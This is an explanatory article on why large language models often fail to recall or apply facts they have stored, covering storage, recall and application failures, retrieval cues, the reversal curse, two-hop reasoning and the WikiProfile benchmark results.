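# Do large language models fail to use what they know, and when does a cue help?

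## What it means for a model to know a fact and not use it

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of human writing, much of which states facts, so a trained model can answer many questions without consulting a document or search engine. Researchers call these closed-book questions. Models get many of them wrong, and a growing body of research suggests that in many cases the model has learned the fact but does not use it. The usual explanation is that the model never learned the fact.

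*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club to illustrate how little a wrong answer reveals about what a model knows. The answer is Oasis. A model might name some other band, yet write "the Boardwalk" when given a Wikipedia passage about Oasis that breaks off just before the name of the club. In that case, training evidently left a link between the band and the club, but the question did not lead the model to use it.

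The other example is real. In February 2026 a puzzle spread on social media: someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. But the car has to be at the car wash. This is an unstated precondition, a fact that the question leaves out and that rules out the obvious answer. The assistants had very likely learned this fact.

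Such errors can have three causes. In a storage failure, the model's parameters do not hold the fact. In a recall failure, they hold it, but the model does not produce it when asked, as with the imagined model and Oasis. In an application failure, the model could state the fact if asked directly, but ignores it when answering a question about something else. The car wash error looks like an application failure. Sometimes the answer omits the precondition, and sometimes it mentions the precondition but goes along with the unworkable plan anyway. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found both patterns in a set of everyday tasks that cannot work as described. For cases where a model had identified the problem but complied anyway, they asked about the relevant common sense separately from the task, and the models could often supply it.

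### From parameters to an answer

A model's parameters are numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterward. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters. If a model has the fact "Oasis, Boardwalk", it has it as a tendency to give certain words a high probability in certain contexts, rather than as an entry among its parameters.

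Models work in tokens, chunks of text that may be a single character, part of a word or a whole word. "Leonardo" might come out as "Leon" followed by "ardo". At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer with tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on is the product of the steps:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

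Decoding is the business of choosing actual tokens from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so a question gets the same answer each time. Sampled decoding draws tokens at random, favouring the probable ones, and repeated runs can differ. (A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours them.)

Suppose that after the Boardwalk question a model assigns a probability of 40 percent to the first token of a wrong band's name and 15 percent to the first token of "Oasis", and that it always finishes a name once it has started. Greedy decoding gives the wrong band every time. Sampling gives Oasis about one time in seven, and sixteen samples have a 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or 93 percent, chance of including at least one right answer. The first token matters a great deal because every later token depends on the ones before it, and a wrong start is hard to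 undo.

So it is hard to tell from one wrong answer why the model got it wrong. It may name the wrong band because training left no trace of the fact, because the right name was its second choice, or because the right name would have come first only if the question had been worded differently. Similarly, a model that advises walking may not know that the car must come along, or it may know this and be able to explain it when asked. Calderon and colleagues raise this objection to accuracy scores in general. The distinction matters in practice because more training data or a larger model may fix a storage failure, while a recall failure suggests working on how the model uses what it already holds.

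### Rival tests of "knows"

Researchers who write that a model knows a fact can mean at least five things. An invented example shows how a model can know a fact in some of these senses but not others. Suppose a model's training data included a page about the clock tower in the town of Velmar, and the page names Ilse Marrant as the architect.

| Test | What the researcher does | Invented result | Does the model know? |
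|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | Asks who designed the Velmar clock tower | "Ilse Marrant" | Yes |
| Answers under every wording | Also asks which clock tower Marrant designed | Names a tower in another town | No |
| Recognises the answer | Repeats the question about Marrant with four towers to choose from | Picks Velmar | Yes |
| Produces it in some sample | Draws sixteen answers to the question about Marrant | Two of them name Velmar | Yes |
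| Carries it in internal activations | Looks for the answer in the model's internal states as it processes the question about Marrant | Velmar scores no higher than other towns | No |

Each of these tests is open to objection on its own. A single correct answer may be a guess or depend on a lucky wording. Requiring success under every wording removes most of the luck, but it also denies knowledge to a model that plainly stored something. Calderon and colleagues therefore distinguish between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model "encodes" a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context that resembles the original text. It "knows" the fact only if more than half of its gradable answers are correct on each of four questions, two wordings in each direction. A model that can finish the Velmar page but cannot identify the tower when asked about Marrant encodes the fact without knowing it.

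As in any multiple-choice test, a model can recognize the right answer without knowing the fact. With four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, and a model can do better by ruling out options it can tell are wrong.

The sampling test is usually called pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The test is generous, because a model that knew only that the answer was one of twenty towns, and picked among them at random, would name the right one at least once in sixteen tries 56 percent of the time. The researcher also needs to know the correct answer to tell which sample is right. As Sok and colleagues put it, pass@k shows that the answer is reachable, not that the model can choose it.

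Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output. Researchers often read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether an answer is true. Sok and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model ranked the correct answer first but did not generate it even after extensive sampling. That would be knowledge that none of the tests on written answers could detect. Calderon and colleagues consider it an open question how reliably readings of activations capture whether a model has encoded a fact, and their own definitions use only what the model writes.

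### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists found the same difficulty in people, and the studies of models borrow their terms. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished available memories, which a person has stored, from accessible ones, which the person can retrieve under current conditions. Koriat (2000) gives the example of an acquaintance's name that someone cannot recall now but may recall later or recognize among other names.

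Their experiment played recorded word lists to high-school students around Toronto, 929 of whom gave usable results. Each word or small group of words followed the name of its category, so students heard "weapons" and then "bomb" and "cannon". Afterwards, half of each class wrote down the words they remembered on blank numbered lines, while the other half had the category names on their answer sheets. Students with the names recalled more words on every list, though on one list the difference was too small to rule out chance. The gap was largest on the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where they recalled almost 20 more words, an increase of 126 percent. Everyone had studied under the same conditions, without knowing which test was coming, so the two halves of a class should have stored the same amount, and the extra words must have been available in memory to the students without the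 names too.

Some of the gain could have come from guessing, since a student who sees "four-footed animals" can write "cow" without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how much guessing could explain, using a 24-word list on which the category names had made only a modest difference. Students given the names wrote an average of 3.1 more words each than students without them. Based on published norms for the words people come up with in each category, lucky guesses among those extra words should have added only about 0.16 correct words per student. The actual gain was 1.7 correct words, more than ten times as much.

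A cue can be strongly linked to the answer and still not help. Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, had people study words such as STEAK next to a weakly related word, "knife", and then sometimes tested them with a strongly related one, "meat". In their second experiment, people recalled about 18 of 24 words when given the weak cues again, 7 with no cue, and between 5 and 6 with strong cues they had not seen during study. In the first experiment, unseen strong cues did help, though less than they helped people who had studied the words alone. Tulving and Thomson stated the general principle, encoding specificity, in 1973. The review *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* explains that a cue is effective only to the extent that the stored memory contains the same information.

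The principle also explains why people sometimes fail to recognize words they can recall, even though recognition is often easier. In Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, sixteen people learned 48 word pairs until they had recalled them all perfectly twice, and then failed to identify about 10 percent of those words in a recognition test. Tulving's explanation is that the first word of a pair was a better cue for the second than seeing the second word itself.

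For language models, all this is an analogy. Sok and colleagues say they claim no shared mechanism, and Calderon and colleagues do not claim that models have human-like cognitive processes. The differences are large. The Toronto students already knew the word "cow" and had to remember that it was on a list they had heard once, a few minutes earlier, whereas a model acquires facts over a long training run that may repeat them many times. Sok and colleagues also note that a person stuck on a word may get its first sound as a hint, but a model's first token can be several letters or the entire word.

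### Kinds of cue, and three ways they raise a score

A cue is anything in the input, or in the model's own earlier text, that may help the model recall or apply a fact. One kind restores context by supplying the sort of text from which the model learned the fact, such as the Velmar page up to the architect's name. Another gives part of the answer, for instance by starting the reply with "Ilse". A third gives a related fact that may lead to the name without containing any part of it, such as that the architect of the tower also built the railway station at Dunholt.

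A cue can also state the relevant fact itself. On a recall question that would be the answer, so this kind of cue is more useful in tests of application, where a researcher can tell the model that the car has to be at the car wash and still leave the decision to the model. Other cues are instructions to think or to check, such as "work out what the task requires before you answer", which need not contain any facts about the case. A cue that states the relevant fact, or tells the model to look for it, is a reminder. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, compared an instruction with added context on the car-wash question. The instruction was a template that had the model write out the situation and the task first, and the added context was a user profile that gave the car's model and where it was parked.

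When a score rises after a cue, the cue may have helped the model access something it had already stored. Models suit this kind of experiment well because their parameters are identical with and without the cue, so what they have stored doesn't change. But the cue also adds information to the input, and the score may have risen because that information made the question easier to answer.

Answer leakage occurs when a cue contains information that would let a model guess the answer without knowing the fact. In an example from Sok and colleagues, a model asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could guess Paris if told that the name starts with "P". If the model considered twenty cities equally likely and two of them began with P, the letter would raise its chance of guessing correctly from 5 percent to 50 percent. Restored context and related facts can also leak the answer by narrowing down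 the place or period. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for leakage by estimating the number of lucky guesses. Sok and colleagues compare the correct first token with a wrong one that is about as plausible, such as "L" for London.

A cue can also shift the model's behaviour in general. After reading a warning about hidden catches, a model may favour the cautious option everywhere, and on the car-wash question that option is right. Li and colleagues distinguish this shift from use of the precondition by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, which someone can do on foot. A model that takes the precondition into account answers "drive" for the wash and "walk" for the gift card. One that simply favours driving answers "drive" both times, but still gets a perfect score on any test that includes only washes.

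Adding words to a question may change a model's answer regardless of what the words mean. To account for this, Li and colleagues compare two clauses of matching length in a question about moving a couch. One says that the couch is far too heavy to carry, and the other describes its light gray fabric cover. Only the difference between their effects measures what stating the precondition contributed.

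## Training experiments in which the stored facts are known exactly

Researchers train models on invented facts because it is hard to know how a model learned a real one. A model that correctly says where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned it from a biography, or it may have seen the same question and answer on the internet. Deleting the question from the training data would not rule this out, because a French or ungrammatical version could remain. When a model answers wrongly, it is hard to establish that the training text contained the fact at all. If Anya Briar Forger is an invented person, a model can only have learned her birthplace from sentences the researchers wrote, and they know exactly how many there were and the order of the information.

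Researchers teach models the invented facts either by pretraining, which trains a new model from scratch on the chosen text, or by fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller set of new examples.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They drew everything at random except the city of work, which depended on the employer, so a person's name gave no hint of the rest. A program then turned each profile into six sentences, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence. In one profile, Anya was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

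Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models on biographies of every person in a population, then fine-tuned them on six questions and answers about each person in one half. They tested the models on the same six questions about the other half. Fine-tuning taught the models the form of the questions and answers, but anything they got right about the second half had to come from the biographies.

With one biography per person, the models memorized the text almost perfectly, choosing the right first token of a detail more than 99 percent of the time. They also learned the answers about the people in the fine-tuning set, but they got only 9.7 percent of the questions about everyone else right. A model more than five times as large, which had gone through the biographies 1,350 times, had the same problem. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on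 people outside the fine-tuning set rose to 96.6 percent.

The facts were the same in both cases. The first model had encoded them, since it could finish the biographies, but it could not recall them when asked.

Rewording and reordering both raised accuracy. Five reworded biographies with the sentences in a fixed order brought it to 41 percent, and five shuffled copies of the same six sentences brought it to 70 percent. A single shuffled biography brought it to only 4.4 percent, less than a single unshuffled one. In the fixed order, the models got a third of the birth dates right because the date always came straight after the name, an advantage that shuffling presumably removed.

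Allen-Zhu and Li also made the facts available by mixing the questions into training from the start instead of adding them afterwards. With one biography per person, accuracy then reached 86.6 percent. They compare this to a student who studies to pass the test, because the models first learned the answers about people in the question set and only later connected them to the biographies.

In another experiment they added a second population of 100,000 "celebrities", who had five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Adding general text instead of the celebrity biographies did not have this effect, so the improvement seems to come from varied text about the same kind of fact.

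### Where the model put the fact

To see why the wording mattered so much, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained models and fitted probes that used the activations at several points in a biography to predict details that came later in the text. In models trained on one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2 percent of the time, roughly chance, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

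So these models had learned to write "Meta Platforms" after a particular run of text that included Anya's name, birth date, birth city, university and major, rather than tying it to her name. In the models trained on five varied biographies of each person, the probes were almost perfect from the first point tested, before any of the details had appeared. A different probe, which used the activations for a person's name on its own, did well on the same datasets where the models answered questions well.

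This may be because, when the same sentences always come in the same order, the model can predict the employer from all the preceding text without relying on the name in particular. When the order varies, only the name always comes first. The result also resembles encoding specificity in people, because the question contains only a small part of the cue that was present when the model stored the fact.

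A probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the probes more freedom to adjust the model and saw no significant improvement. The stronger evidence against this possibility is that when the training text changed, the probe results and the model's answers changed together.

### Using a fact that the model can recall

In a second *Physics of Language Models* paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether models can use facts they are able to recall. Their models could recall nearly every birth date and 98 percent of majors. They asked questions that depended on those facts without asking for them directly, such as whether Anya was born in an even month, or in a later month than Sabrina. They also gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score, which the models had to work out from examples, and asked which of two people had the luckier major.

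They fine-tuned some models to answer directly and others on a mixture in which half of the examples included the relevant fact before the answer, as in "October; September. No." The results below are from models fine-tuned on data about 50,000 people and tested on the other 50,000.

| Question | Guessing | Trained to answer directly | Trained on the mixture, answers directly | Trained on the mixture, writes the fact first |
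|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Which of two people has the luckier major? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is one major than the other? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

The models learned to tell even months from odd ones without writing the month down, but they needed far more training examples than sorting twelve months would seem to require. After training on examples about 10,000 people, they were still right only 76 percent of the time.

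Majors are the more telling case because the models could recall them and, as the last column shows, the examples contained enough information to learn the ranking. Yet when the models had to answer directly, without first writing out the majors, they did barely better than chance, and Allen-Zhu and Li report that 2.5 million training examples hardly changed that. Practice at writing out the majors did not improve the models' direct answers either.

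Here the model fails to apply facts it has stored, and other explanations are largely ruled out. The cue also helps without leaking the answer, because the model writes the cue from what it has stored.

Some models could give Anya's full birth date but failed when asked only for the year. The training text gave dates in the form "October 2, 1996", and the models apparently had to produce the month and day before they could give the year.

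### Facts learned in one direction

The biographies always began with the person's name, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the models could give the name when told all the other details. For example, they asked who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Accuracy was close to zero even when the models only had to give a first name. Training on five varied biographies per person did not help, and neither did mixing such questions into the training from the start. The models succeeded only when the training text put some of the details before the name.

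Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same thing by fine-tuning existing models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and wrote 30 versions of each fact. In one group of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another the description did. A third group had facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements can be reversed.

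On new questions in the trained order, GPT-3 gave the right description 50.0 percent of the time and the right name, which is easier to match exactly, 96.7 percent. In the reverse order, the scores were 0.0 and 0.1 percent.

A model can score zero even if the correct name is its second most likely answer. Berglund and colleagues checked for this by comparing the probability that the models gave to the correct name with the probability they gave to a random one. They did this for three training runs at each of four model sizes and found no significant difference in any of the twelve comparisons, so drawing more samples would not have produced the correct name any more often than a wrong one.

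*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation for the reversal curse. When a model learns by predicting the next token, a sentence that names Daphne Barrington before the film she directed trains it to go from her name to the film, but not from the film to her name.

The failure still appears in newer models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, scored near zero on reversal after ordinary training. But Allen-Zhu and Li's 2023 view that this is a fundamental limitation of generative models has not held up. Coda-Forno and colleagues raised Gemma's score on the invented celebrities to 45 percent by changing the training examples. Each example showed a fact with a part blanked out and then the full sentence, so the model sometimes had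 to write "Daphne Barrington" after seeing the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) also reports success with ordinary left-to-right models by altering only the training data.

But such models may not have learned that a fact can be read both ways. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never blanked out the name, accuracy fell back to zero, so the models needed direct practice in producing it. The activations for a fact and for its reverse were also far apart. In Gemma, a probe could not distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries, although their probe would have missed a nonlinear link.

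### The same facts in the prompt

The GPT-3 models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave them the fact and three worked examples, then asked for the fact the other way round. The models were right in 100 percent of cases, except that the smallest one scored 96.67 percent in one direction. This rules out the reversal itself as the difficulty, but it cannot show what the models have stored, because the prompt supplies the fact.

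Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more systematic in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either as training examples or in a long prompt. For the celebrities, they compared the probability of the correct name with that of three wrong ones. The model with the facts in its prompt was almost always right. A model that had never seen the facts scored near chance, and the fine-tuned model scored near zero.

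That is worse than guessing. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had practised writing, whatever the description. This habit, learned in fine-tuning, would have overridden any weak link between Daphne and her film, so a score of zero on this test is poor evidence that the model stored nothing.

The gap was smaller on another dataset that Lampinen and colleagues built, a set of 110 connected categories modelled on real animals and objects but with nonsense words for everything. Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. They attribute this to related facts that can lead to the same conclusion. For example, a model that learns "birds include eagles" may also learn that eagles have wings, which makes "eagles are birds" more likely. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better overall, but it hardly helped with categories about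 which the model had only one fact.

They also closed much of the gap by having a model read the training material and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. On the celebrities this worked about as well as putting everything in the prompt, and on several other tests it worked better. The extra text followed from the original facts, so the gain came from putting them in a form the model could use.

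A model can fail to combine facts even when they are in its prompt. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that required linking several facts in the prompt. The model got 94 to 97 percent right when the facts described where things were, 73 to 79 percent when they described family relationships, and none when they gave numbers to add up in steps.

### Combining two facts

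In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether a model can combine two facts it learned separately. They taught models that Russ is married to Hay and, in a different document, that Hay was born in Showing. Then they asked which city Russ's spouse was born in.

A model that can write out its steps goes from Russ to Hay, writes "Hay", and then only has to recall where Hay was born, which closely matches the fact it learned. A model that must answer immediately has to identify Hay internally and use that to find the birthplace, Showing, before it writes anything.

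A language model's architecture makes it hard to combine two stored facts without writing out the steps. The model passes its input through a stack of layers in a fixed order. Suppose it has to find where Russ's spouse, Hay, was born, and it stores the marriage in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10. By the time it finds Hay, the computation has already passed layer 10. Writing out the steps avoids this problem because the model starts again from the first layer for each new token.

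Balesni and colleagues created 693 such chains and trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the individual facts. For 450 of the chains, they also trained the models on the combined question, with and without written steps. They kept the combined questions for the other 243 as a test. The models learned the individual facts perfectly and did well on the test when they wrote out their steps, but performed at chance when they didn't.

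Facts being stored in the wrong order across the layers can't explain all of this. As Balesni and colleagues point out, if facts were spread evenly through the model, about half the pairs would have the first fact in a lower layer than the second, which is the right order. They also tried to force this order in Llama by training the first fact of each chain into lower layers and the second into higher ones, but the model still failed. They suspect that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model a representation of Hay that helps it write her name but not look up other facts about her.

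In the revised 2025 version of the paper, however, Llama answered some of the combined questions correctly when both facts had been in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated chains. When the facts shared a document, Llama could have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing, so its success may not have involved two steps.

Balesni and colleagues taught Llama invented facts about invented people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that required combining a new fact with one from pretraining, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. No document could have connected Nadia to Martin Odersky, Scala's creator. Llama recalled more than 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the old ones. If it had combined every pair it could recall, it would have answered about 64 percent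 of the combined questions correctly (0.99 × 0.65). Without writing any steps, it answered about 20 percent correctly, a little under a third of what its recall would have allowed.

It is still unclear why one old fact makes such a difference. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* found evidence that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-step questions directly, but only once if it writes out the steps. Pretraining may have given Llama a second copy of the fact about Scala, stored where it could serve as the second step, while a newly taught fact about Hay would have no such copy. Balesni and colleagues did not test this explanation.

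### What carries over to large models

Real training text is much more varied than the text in these experiments. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the synthetic biographies as "quite templatic". Allen-Zhu and Li saw similar patterns when they had a Llama model write more natural biographies, but those still contained the same six details. The internet covers Lincoln in many different wordings and orders, so the 9.7 percent figure is very weak evidence about how well a large model can recall his birthplace. It is more relevant to a subject like the Velmar clock tower, which might appear on a single page. Even there, the celebrity experiment gives some reason for optimism, since varied text about well-known buildings could help a model recall facts about obscure ones.

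Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse would persist even if a model trained on the entire internet, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. Rare facts, unlike common ones, may be stated in only one direction. Asking deployed models reverse questions can show how much this matters in practice.

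Another limitation is that most of these experiments mainly scored recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that recall and recognition emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. Testing only recall at one point in training can therefore miss knowledge that a recognition test would detect. Small models may also lack the capacity to store all the facts. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters was trained on each fact about 15,000 invented people 5,780 times and could still recall only 83.8 percent of the facts. The dataset's size was meant to strain the model, so some of those errors are probably storage failures.

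GPT-4, a large model at the time, also had difficulty applying facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that it could state celebrities' birth dates 99 percent of the time, but when it had to say directly which of two people was born earlier, it was right 71.1 percent of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950 and only 52.3 percent for those born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that the model had seen fewer examples for the earlier period, but dates within a single decade are also closer together and may be harder to compare. They expected larger models to have the same trouble.

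Later models do much better on a related task. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death, without letting them write out any steps. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 percent and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent. The questions use real-world facts, so the models may have seen some of the combinations before, but probably not many as odd as the one about Tesla.

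Accuracy fell quickly as the number of steps increased. Gemini 3 Pro got 34 percent of three-step questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. This fits with *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, in which Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch. Those models could learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps.

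## Comparing what models can complete with what they can answer

Researchers can't control what a deployed model has read, so they have to use its answers to infer what it has stored. One way is to test the same fact in several forms and see whether the model can produce it in some but not others.

### Filling in the blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested facts in only one form, as sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word above about 21,000 others. Their best model was BERT-large, a Google model trained to fill in blanks. It was right on 32.3 percent of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 22 percent.

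Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence for each type of fact and found that other sentences sometimes worked better, so they described their score as a lower bound on what the model knew. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise that bound with new wordings, which they found by searching Wikipedia for sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact and by translating existing wordings into German and back. For the smaller BERT-base, using the best single wording for each type of fact raised accuracy from 31.1 to 34.1 percent, and combining several wordings raised it to 39.6 percent. A one-word change, from "plays in" to "plays at", raised BERT's accuracy in identifying athletes' positions by 23 percentage points.

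If a fact counts as known whenever any of the wordings works, BERT-base knew 52.6 percent of the facts. This figure is harder to interpret, because a model whose guesses vary across dozens of wordings will sometimes be right by luck. A lucky guess is likely for some types of fact, such as people's native languages, where the answer was French more than half the time.

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether models give the same answer when a sentence is reworded. A model is inconsistent if it completes "*Seinfeld* premiered on" with NBC but "*Seinfeld* originally aired on" with ABC. They assembled 328 wordings for 38 types of fact and made the task easier by limiting the models to answers of the right type. Even so, BERT-large gave the same answer to two wordings 61.1 percent of the time.

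How many facts BERT-large could be said to know depended on the rule for counting them. It got 48.1 percent right with one standard wording, 65.7 percent with at least one of the wordings tested, and 29.5 percent with every wording.

### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, which most large models were probably trained on. Each fact comes with ten questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

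Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact. In one, the model receives the start of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist", and has to continue it. In the other, it receives the same passage with the unfinished sentence turned into a question about the bassist's name. Calderon and colleagues added this second version because chat models sometimes continue a passage sensibly without stating the fact.

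Four more questions, given without the passage, test whether the model knows the fact. Two "direct" questions ask for the bassist, whose name comes later in the article than the band's. Two "reverse" questions ask for the band. Each pair has a formal version close to the article's wording and a conversational one, which refers to "three guys from Friends Again". The last four questions repeat these four as multiple choice.

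Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Answers that are only partly right, or that neither give nor contradict the right answer, do not count. A model with three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four of these would get a grade of 0.75. It passes a question if the grade is above 0.5. This makes the definitions of encoding and knowing exact:

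- **Encoded:** the model passes *either* of the two questions with the passage.
- **Known:** the model passes *all four* open questions without it.

Calderon and colleagues chose this asymmetry deliberately. They reason that a model shows it has stored a fact by producing it once, in any context, but that a model that knows a fact should be able to give it however someone asks.

They also tested the four open questions with thinking, meaning that the model wrote some text before answering. Combining the results gives five profiles:

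| Profile | Encoded? | Known? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No, even with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

### What the models had stored and could recall

Calderon and colleagues collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 models. The table shows results for seven of them when they answered without thinking. The last column is the number of facts a model recalled directly divided by the number it had encoded.

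| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Encoded but not recalled directly | Share of encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 13.5% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 40.2% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 40.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8% | 43.5% | 39.3% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 33.7% | 65% |
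| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 25.8% | 74% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, frontier models in 2025, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent directly, but recalled more than half of those with thinking.

In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the share of facts the model failed to encode fell from 85 percent in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23 percent in the 27-billion-parameter version. Over the same range, the share encoded but not recalled directly rose from 13.5 to 40 percent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling improves storage more than recall and does not necessarily improve what a model can access.

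The last column of the table shows that recall also improved with model size, even though recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors. The smallest Gemma model directly recalled 6 percent of the facts it had encoded, and the largest recalled 47 percent. The largest model still had more recall failures in total because it had encoded many more facts.

Calderon and colleagues roughly estimated how often a fact appears in training text from visits to its Wikipedia page. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues argue that frontier models have stored most rare facts but have trouble recalling them, whereas earlier researchers had mostly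 attributed errors about rare facts to limited capacity.

Twelve of the 13 models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 percent. With multiple choice, however, nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link both ways, and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

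Multiple choice may be unable to show whether a model has stored a link in both directions. Suppose a model has stored only the link from Love and Money to Bobby Paterson. Asked which band Paterson formed, it may fail to name the band. But if Love and Money is one of the options, the model can start from the band and use the link in the direction it learned. Failing the open question would still be a recall failure under Calderon and colleagues' definitions because the fact is encoded, even though the model stored the link in only one direction.

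Wrong options can also be easier to rule out in one direction. In the reverse question about Paterson, the wrong options are Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question mentions that the other founders came from Friends Again, so a model can easily reject that option. The wording of wrong options can also affect accuracy. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Frontier models were also sensitive to the rewording.

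### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at least once in two attempts, but as known only if it succeeds in four out of four. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that using a loose test for storage and a strict one for recall makes some gap between the two inevitable.

As an illustration, suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing any of the six questions, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent of one another. Then:

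Encoded = 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent

Known = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent

This model would look much like the frontier models in the study, even though the passage does not help it at all.

But independence is too strong an assumption. The two wordings of a question have the same answer, so a model that passes one will usually pass the other, and a model that never learned the fact will probably fail all six. At the opposite extreme, where a model passes either every question about a fact or none of them, both rates would be 90 percent and there would be no gap.

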